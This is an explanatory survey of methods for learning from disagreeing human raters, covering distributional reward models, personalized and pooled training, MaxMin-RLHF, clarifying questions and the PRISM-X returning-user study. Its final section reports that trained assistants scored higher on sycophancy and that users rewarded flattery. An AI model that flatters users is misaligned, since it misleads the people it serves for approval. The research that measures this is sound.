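Developers can use everyone's judgments without reducing them to one score per answer. A reward model can predict how much people disagree about an answer, or predict each person's choices separately. Training can prioritize whichever group the assistant serves worst, or the assistant can find out what a user wants before answering. The baseline for each method is pooled training, which fits one set of scores to everyone's judgments and can learn even from people who made only one comparison.

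### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which uses the same anonymous comparisons as ordinary training but gives each answer a range of scores. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Another version gives each answer a probability for every score on a fixed list.

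Anonymous comparisons can reveal how much opinions vary because a divisive answer sometimes loses even to a poor one. Suppose answers A and B tie 50–50, but A beats a poor answer 98% of the time and B beats it only 69%. No Bradley-Terry scores fit these results, because a tie gives A and B equal scores, and they would then beat the poor answer equally often. The new formula fits if A and B both have a mean of 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 4, and everyone scores the poor answer at −2.

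Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments. They measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than disagreement about each answer. With the mean-and-deviation version, the share was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The lower combined share shows that the method detected the mixed instructions, although it was given no information about them.

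They then ranked answers cautiously, by the score at the bottom 1% of each answer's range. The table shows how the models trained on the combined data did on jailbreaks and on ordinary helpfulness judgments.

| Reward model | Scored the harmful answer higher | Matched people's choices on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
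| Mean and deviation, ranked cautiously | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, ranked cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the ordinary one on jailbreaks until the researchers used the extra information to avoid divisive answers. But this ranking can be too cautious. In the example above, the bottom 1% of A's range is −2.3, so the poor answer at −2 would rank above A, although 98% of people prefer A. The method also doesn't identify who would like a divisive answer, so it can't help the assistant give that answer to them.

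In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues improved the method by using several ratings of each pair, including ties and the strength of each preference. They also allowed a rater's opinions of two similar answers to be related. For example, raters who disagree about whether an answer is any good would still all prefer it to a copy with a typo.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well each model identified strongly disputed pairs. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen disputed pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, AUROC rose from 0.46 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels to 0.62 for the new model, while accuracy at predicting raters' choices stayed at 66%. On HelpSteer2, a version of the new model that predicted how many raters would give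 each score from 1 to 5 raised AUROC from 0.49 to 0.65, but was slightly less accurate than the Bradley-Terry model.

Part of the improvement only brought the models up to chance, because small score gaps had predicted disputes slightly worse than guessing. If the researchers had treated large gaps as the sign of a dispute instead, one public reward model would have had an AUROC of 0.60 on MultiPref, close to the new method's 0.62. An AUROC of 0.62 is useful for choosing which pairs to show to more raters, but not for deciding automatically which pairs are disputed.

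A developer can also keep a single score for each answer and use the gap between two answers' scores to reflect disagreement. Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model judge each training pair ten times, then trained the reward model to score the two answers further apart when the ten verdicts agreed. On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the reward model's correlation with people's estimates of what others would prefer rose from 0.57 to 0.63. This method needs no new human ratings, but it relies on variation in a language model's verdicts to approximate disagreement between people.

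### Predicting each person's choices

Early work on modeling raters separately concerned labels such as "toxic" or "hateful". In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained networks with a separate output for each rater. These networks did as well as or better than networks trained on majority labels. The same year, Gordon and colleagues introduced jury learning, in which a model predicts how individual raters would label an item and the developer chooses the mix of people on the simulated jury. A model with a separate output for each rater has no output for a new user.

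Variational preference learning infers a new user's tastes from a few of their choices. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024), Poddar, Wan and colleagues trained two networks together. The first takes several of a person's comparisons and produces a short list of numbers, z, that summarizes their taste. The second scores each answer using both z and the text. The Bradley-Terry formula then converts two such scores, r(A, z) and r(B, z), into the probability that this person prefers A.

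Training rewards accurate predictions and penalizes values of z far from a standard distribution, which limits how much the first network can infer from a few choices. With the egg question, z might record that someone usually picks short answers, so B would score higher for that person. *PAL* (2024) similarly models each person as having an ideal point and preferring answers closer to it.

Poddar and colleagues simulated two users, one who always chose the more helpful answer and one who always chose the more honest answer, and kept only the pairs on which they disagreed. A model trained on both users' pooled choices was 50% accurate, no better than guessing, while the new method reached 75%. With four simulated users, the pooled model reached 53% and the new method 61%.

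Real people are harder to predict. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on data from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. In the method the paper introduces, a language model guesses why a person made certain choices, keeps the explanations that help predict that person's other choices, and writes a description of the person. The reward model then takes the description and some of the person's past choices as input. The table shows each method's accuracy with an eight-billion-parameter model.

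| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Pooled model with descriptions and past choices | 69.7% | 62.7% |

The pooled model beat both existing personalized methods. Adding descriptions made no clear difference, given margins of error of nearly two points on PRISM and over five on Chatbot Arena. The test partly favored the pooled model because it trained on all the data, while the existing personalized methods could use data only from people with at least five comparisons. But being able to use everyone's data is also an advantage of pooling.

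On the same benchmark, *P-GenRM* (2026) reports average gains of 2 to 3% over the previous best method, and it also beat a pooled model. Simulated users remain common in this research. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) adapts a reward model to each user at the time of use, but all three of its test benchmarks construct or simulate their users' preferences.

### A test with returning users

The most direct comparison with pooled training comes from an experiment in which people judged assistants trained on their own past ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four versions of Meta's Llama without knowing which was which:

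- **Standard:** Llama as Meta released it.
- **Pooled:** Llama with further training on all PRISM participants' comparisons.
- **Personalized:** Llama with the same training, plus a learned code for each participant that goes in front of the prompt.
- **Described:** Llama without further training but with a written description of the participant.

| Version | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with standard (0–100 scale) |
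|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | – |
| Described | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled training therefore produced about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. Personalization added the other 1.5 points, a statistically significant gain. But when participants ranked the versions after their conversations, the difference between personalized and pooled training was not significant.

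Answer length affected these results, because both trained versions wrote longer answers and participants tended to choose longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for length, the pooled version lost more of its advantage than the personalized one did, so individual codes may have contributed more than they appear to in the raw ratings. The described version did poorly in large part because its answers were shorter.

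Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant. The simulated users ranked the four versions in the same overall order as people did. But even when given a participant's conversations, GPT-4o picked that participant's favorite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings in the same session agreed on a favorite 69% of the time. A simulation can therefore get the average result right but poorly predict whether personalization works for a particular person.

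### Protecting the worst-served group

Instead of adapting to each person, a developer can train one assistant to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with comparisons from raters whose groups are unknown. Their algorithm starts with several reward models, assigns raters to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model on its own raters, and repeats. The assistant's training then maximizes

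the lowest group's average score − β × (KL penalty)

Chakraborty and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a single reward model must misrepresent a group more as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks. In their movie-review example, the majority cared about positive sentiment and the minority about conciseness. An assistant trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews and ignored conciseness. They report that their method did better than existing ones with both a small and a larger language model.

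In the earlier example with a short, a medium and a detailed answer, pooled training favored the short answer, which was worth 0 to 40% of people. Protecting the worst-served group would instead favor the medium answer, which was worth 0.9 to everyone.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that an average can favor a change that helps most users but harms a small group, even if each person in the small group loses as much as each other person gains. But a developer who protects only the worst-served group would have to reject a change that gave 99% of users a gain of 0.5 each if the other 1%, who are already the worst off, each lost 0.01.

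It is also hard to know who is worst off, because comparisons don't show where each group's scale begins. Poddar and colleagues faced a related problem with individual users, so they replaced each score with the average probability that the person would prefer that answer to others. This puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, but it can hide how strongly people feel. If people always choose the answer they value more, the medium answer scores no higher for either group than giving the short and detailed answers half the time each. Yet the smaller group values that mixture at 0.5 on average and the medium answer at 0.9.

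Noise could also make the method fail. If one of the groups the algorithm finds consisted of people who clicked at random, their reward model would give every answer about the same score. Training could not raise their average, and the KL penalty would count against any change to the assistant. If every group's scores start from an average of 0, leaving the assistant untrained would be the best result under this rule. In pooled training, random clicks would only shrink the gaps between scores.

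### Asking, offering alternatives and following stated preferences

An assistant can serve people with different needs by finding out what each one wants. It could ask whether the user has boiled an egg before, or give the times first and then offer an explanation. The user's reply becomes part of the prompt, so raters don't have to guess who is asking. An ordinary pooled reward model can then learn that a short answer is better when the user has asked for one.

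Questions take up the user's time, so they are worth asking only when people's needs differ enough. Suppose the right egg answer is worth 1 to a user and the other is worth 0.6. If 60% of people want the long answer, always giving it is worth 0.84 on average, so a question is worthwhile if the interruption lowers the value to the user by less than 0.16. If 95% want the long answer, the interruption has to lower it by less than 0.02. A model that predicts disagreement could help decide when to ask.

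Many evaluations discourage assistants from asking clarifying questions. On unclear requests, Zhang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*) found that an AI judge gave clarifying questions an average score of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for answers that covered several interpretations. They also used their distributional model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test based on real users' requests. In six unclear cases where an assistant had asked for clarification, the assistant that asked lost five times. A developer who trained on such verdicts would teach the assistant to guess what users mean instead of asking them.

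Users may need help to say what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes guiding them as they reflect on their values, then turning the result into preferences that a model can use. Another option is to ask them to compare specific pairs of answers. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues chose the comparisons that would reveal most about a user and needed half as many to reach the same performance.

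An assistant that knows someone's preferences may still use them badly. *PairPref* gave eight recent models a stored preference and two situations, one where it should guide the answer and one where it shouldn't. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71–92% of pairs, and got both answers right in 4–18%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared answers that used their stored details with answers that didn't. When the model had ordinary instructions, they preferred the personalized answer 39% of the time and the other one 42%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use personal details wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%.

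The same study suggests that many users share some of this judgment. The researchers trained a reward model on participants' strong preferences, using twelve features such as whether the remembered details were relevant and whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions. It correctly predicted 72.8% of the choices of people who weren't in its training data, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge. The model used the same weights for everyone, so pooled judgments can help an assistant learn when to personalize.

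### Why the answers in the data have to differ

None of these methods can learn a preference that the comparisons don't reveal. If both answers about eggs are long in every comparison, a developer can't find out who wants a short one, no matter how many people take part.

Zhang and colleagues at Meta, who surveyed values in five countries, tested this before collecting Community Alignment. They tried to steer models toward each of four kinds of values: traditional, secular-rational, survival and self-expression. They used four standard methods:

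- showing the model ten examples in its prompt
- training it to imitate the preferred answers
- training it directly on comparisons
- reinforcement learning

Each method used PRISM's prompts with three sets of candidate answers. One set came from independent runs of Llama, and another from the 21 models in the original PRISM study. For the third, the researchers asked Llama to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, without saying which values. In each comparison, an AI judge picked the answer that better matched the target value. The judge later compared the steered model's answers with the original model's.

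The three training methods produced win rates close to 50% with either set of independently written answers, and around 70–90% with the deliberately varied answers. One model asked for variety therefore provided much better training data than 21 models answering independently. In a separate check on the survey's prompts, asking for variety raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%.

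The experiment tested whether the candidate answers let a model learn a value, not how well the model learns from people. The AI judge applied one value throughout, so its choices were probably more consistent than a person's. The researchers also steered toward one value at a time, so the experiment doesn't show that a single assistant could serve people with opposite values. Varied answers don't make pooled training fair either, because an answer's average win rate still depends on which answers it competes against.

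Community Alignment also records which rater made each choice. Methods that model individual raters usually need this information. Its typical rater made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts. HH-RLHF doesn't identify its raters. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) tries to recover different preferences from such anonymous data by looking for separate directions of disagreement. Even if this works, the developer has to learn which direction suits a new user.

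### Few judgments and unstable preferences

Developers can learn little about one person's preferences from a few comparisons. The typical Chatbot Arena user in Ryan and colleagues' benchmark had made seven comparisons. If a person picks the long answer in six of seven, the developer might estimate that they prefer long answers 86% of the time, but an estimate from seven choices can easily be wrong by 25 percentage points or more.

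When a person has made only a few comparisons, the best way to estimate their preferences is to borrow information from other people. Suppose someone chose the long answer in 6 of 7 comparisons, while 60% of all choices favor long answers. If the developer gives that average the weight of 13 comparisons, the estimate for this person becomes (6 + 0.6 × 13)/20, or 69%. The average matters less as the person makes more choices. *PEBS* (2026) uses this method, called shrinkage, to correct a pooled reward model for each PRISM participant. More data from each person also helps: when Ryan and colleagues gave an AI judge more of each Chatbot Arena user's past choices, its accuracy rose by about 0.8 percentage points per added comparison.

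More data can't make a person's choices fully predictable if that person chooses inconsistently. In the small repeat test described earlier, people made the same choice again 68% of the time. Someone who picks their favorite 80% of the time would repeat their choices at that rate, and even a perfect model of that person would predict only 80% of them. This limit is rough because the test was small, but it suggests limited room to improve on a pooled model that is already right 64–68% of the time.

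Some preferences seem to last. When PRISM participants saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. But people easily agree with their own general statements, and 47% edited theirs when given the chance. The personalized version's small advantage is better evidence, because it came from two-year-old ratings. A developer could reasonably personalize settled preferences, such as how much detail someone wants, and rely on pooled judgments for the rest.

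### Flattery and the choice of groups

An assistant that learns what each user likes may also learn to flatter them. Ryan and colleagues warn that personalization could make sycophancy worse. In the PRISM-X experiment, an AI judge scored the two trained versions half a point higher than the two untrained ones on a 1-to-10 sycophancy scale. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations that were more sycophantic, even after the researchers adjusted for length and other traits. But one of the trained versions used pooled judgments, and the researchers reported the increase for both together, so the result doesn't show that personalization increases sycophancy more than pooling does.

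A developer can reduce the risk by having the assistant adapt length, format and technical level to the user while a shared standard covers accuracy. The two egg answers give the same times, so choosing between them by length can't mislead anyone. Separating what to personalize from what to share is harder for political or moral questions, where people disagree about what belongs in the shared standard.

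Users also care how an assistant learns about them, which accuracy scores don't measure. PRISM-X participants rated the acceptability of methods based on their explicit judgments or stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits.

Someone still has to choose the groups. In jury learning, the developer decides who sits on the jury. MaxMin-RLHF finds groups from raters' choices, but the developer has to decide how many to look for. With two groups, the algorithm might separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones, and split a small religious minority between them. Modeling individuals avoids the need to choose groups, but requires more data about each person.

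Pooled training also involves a choice about how much each rater counts. Unless the developer adjusts the weights, a rater who makes 67 comparisons has almost ten times as much influence as one who makes seven, and a group that few raters belong to has hardly any. The developer of a simulated jury has to specify who is on it, and if the developer publishes the jury's composition, other people can object to it.
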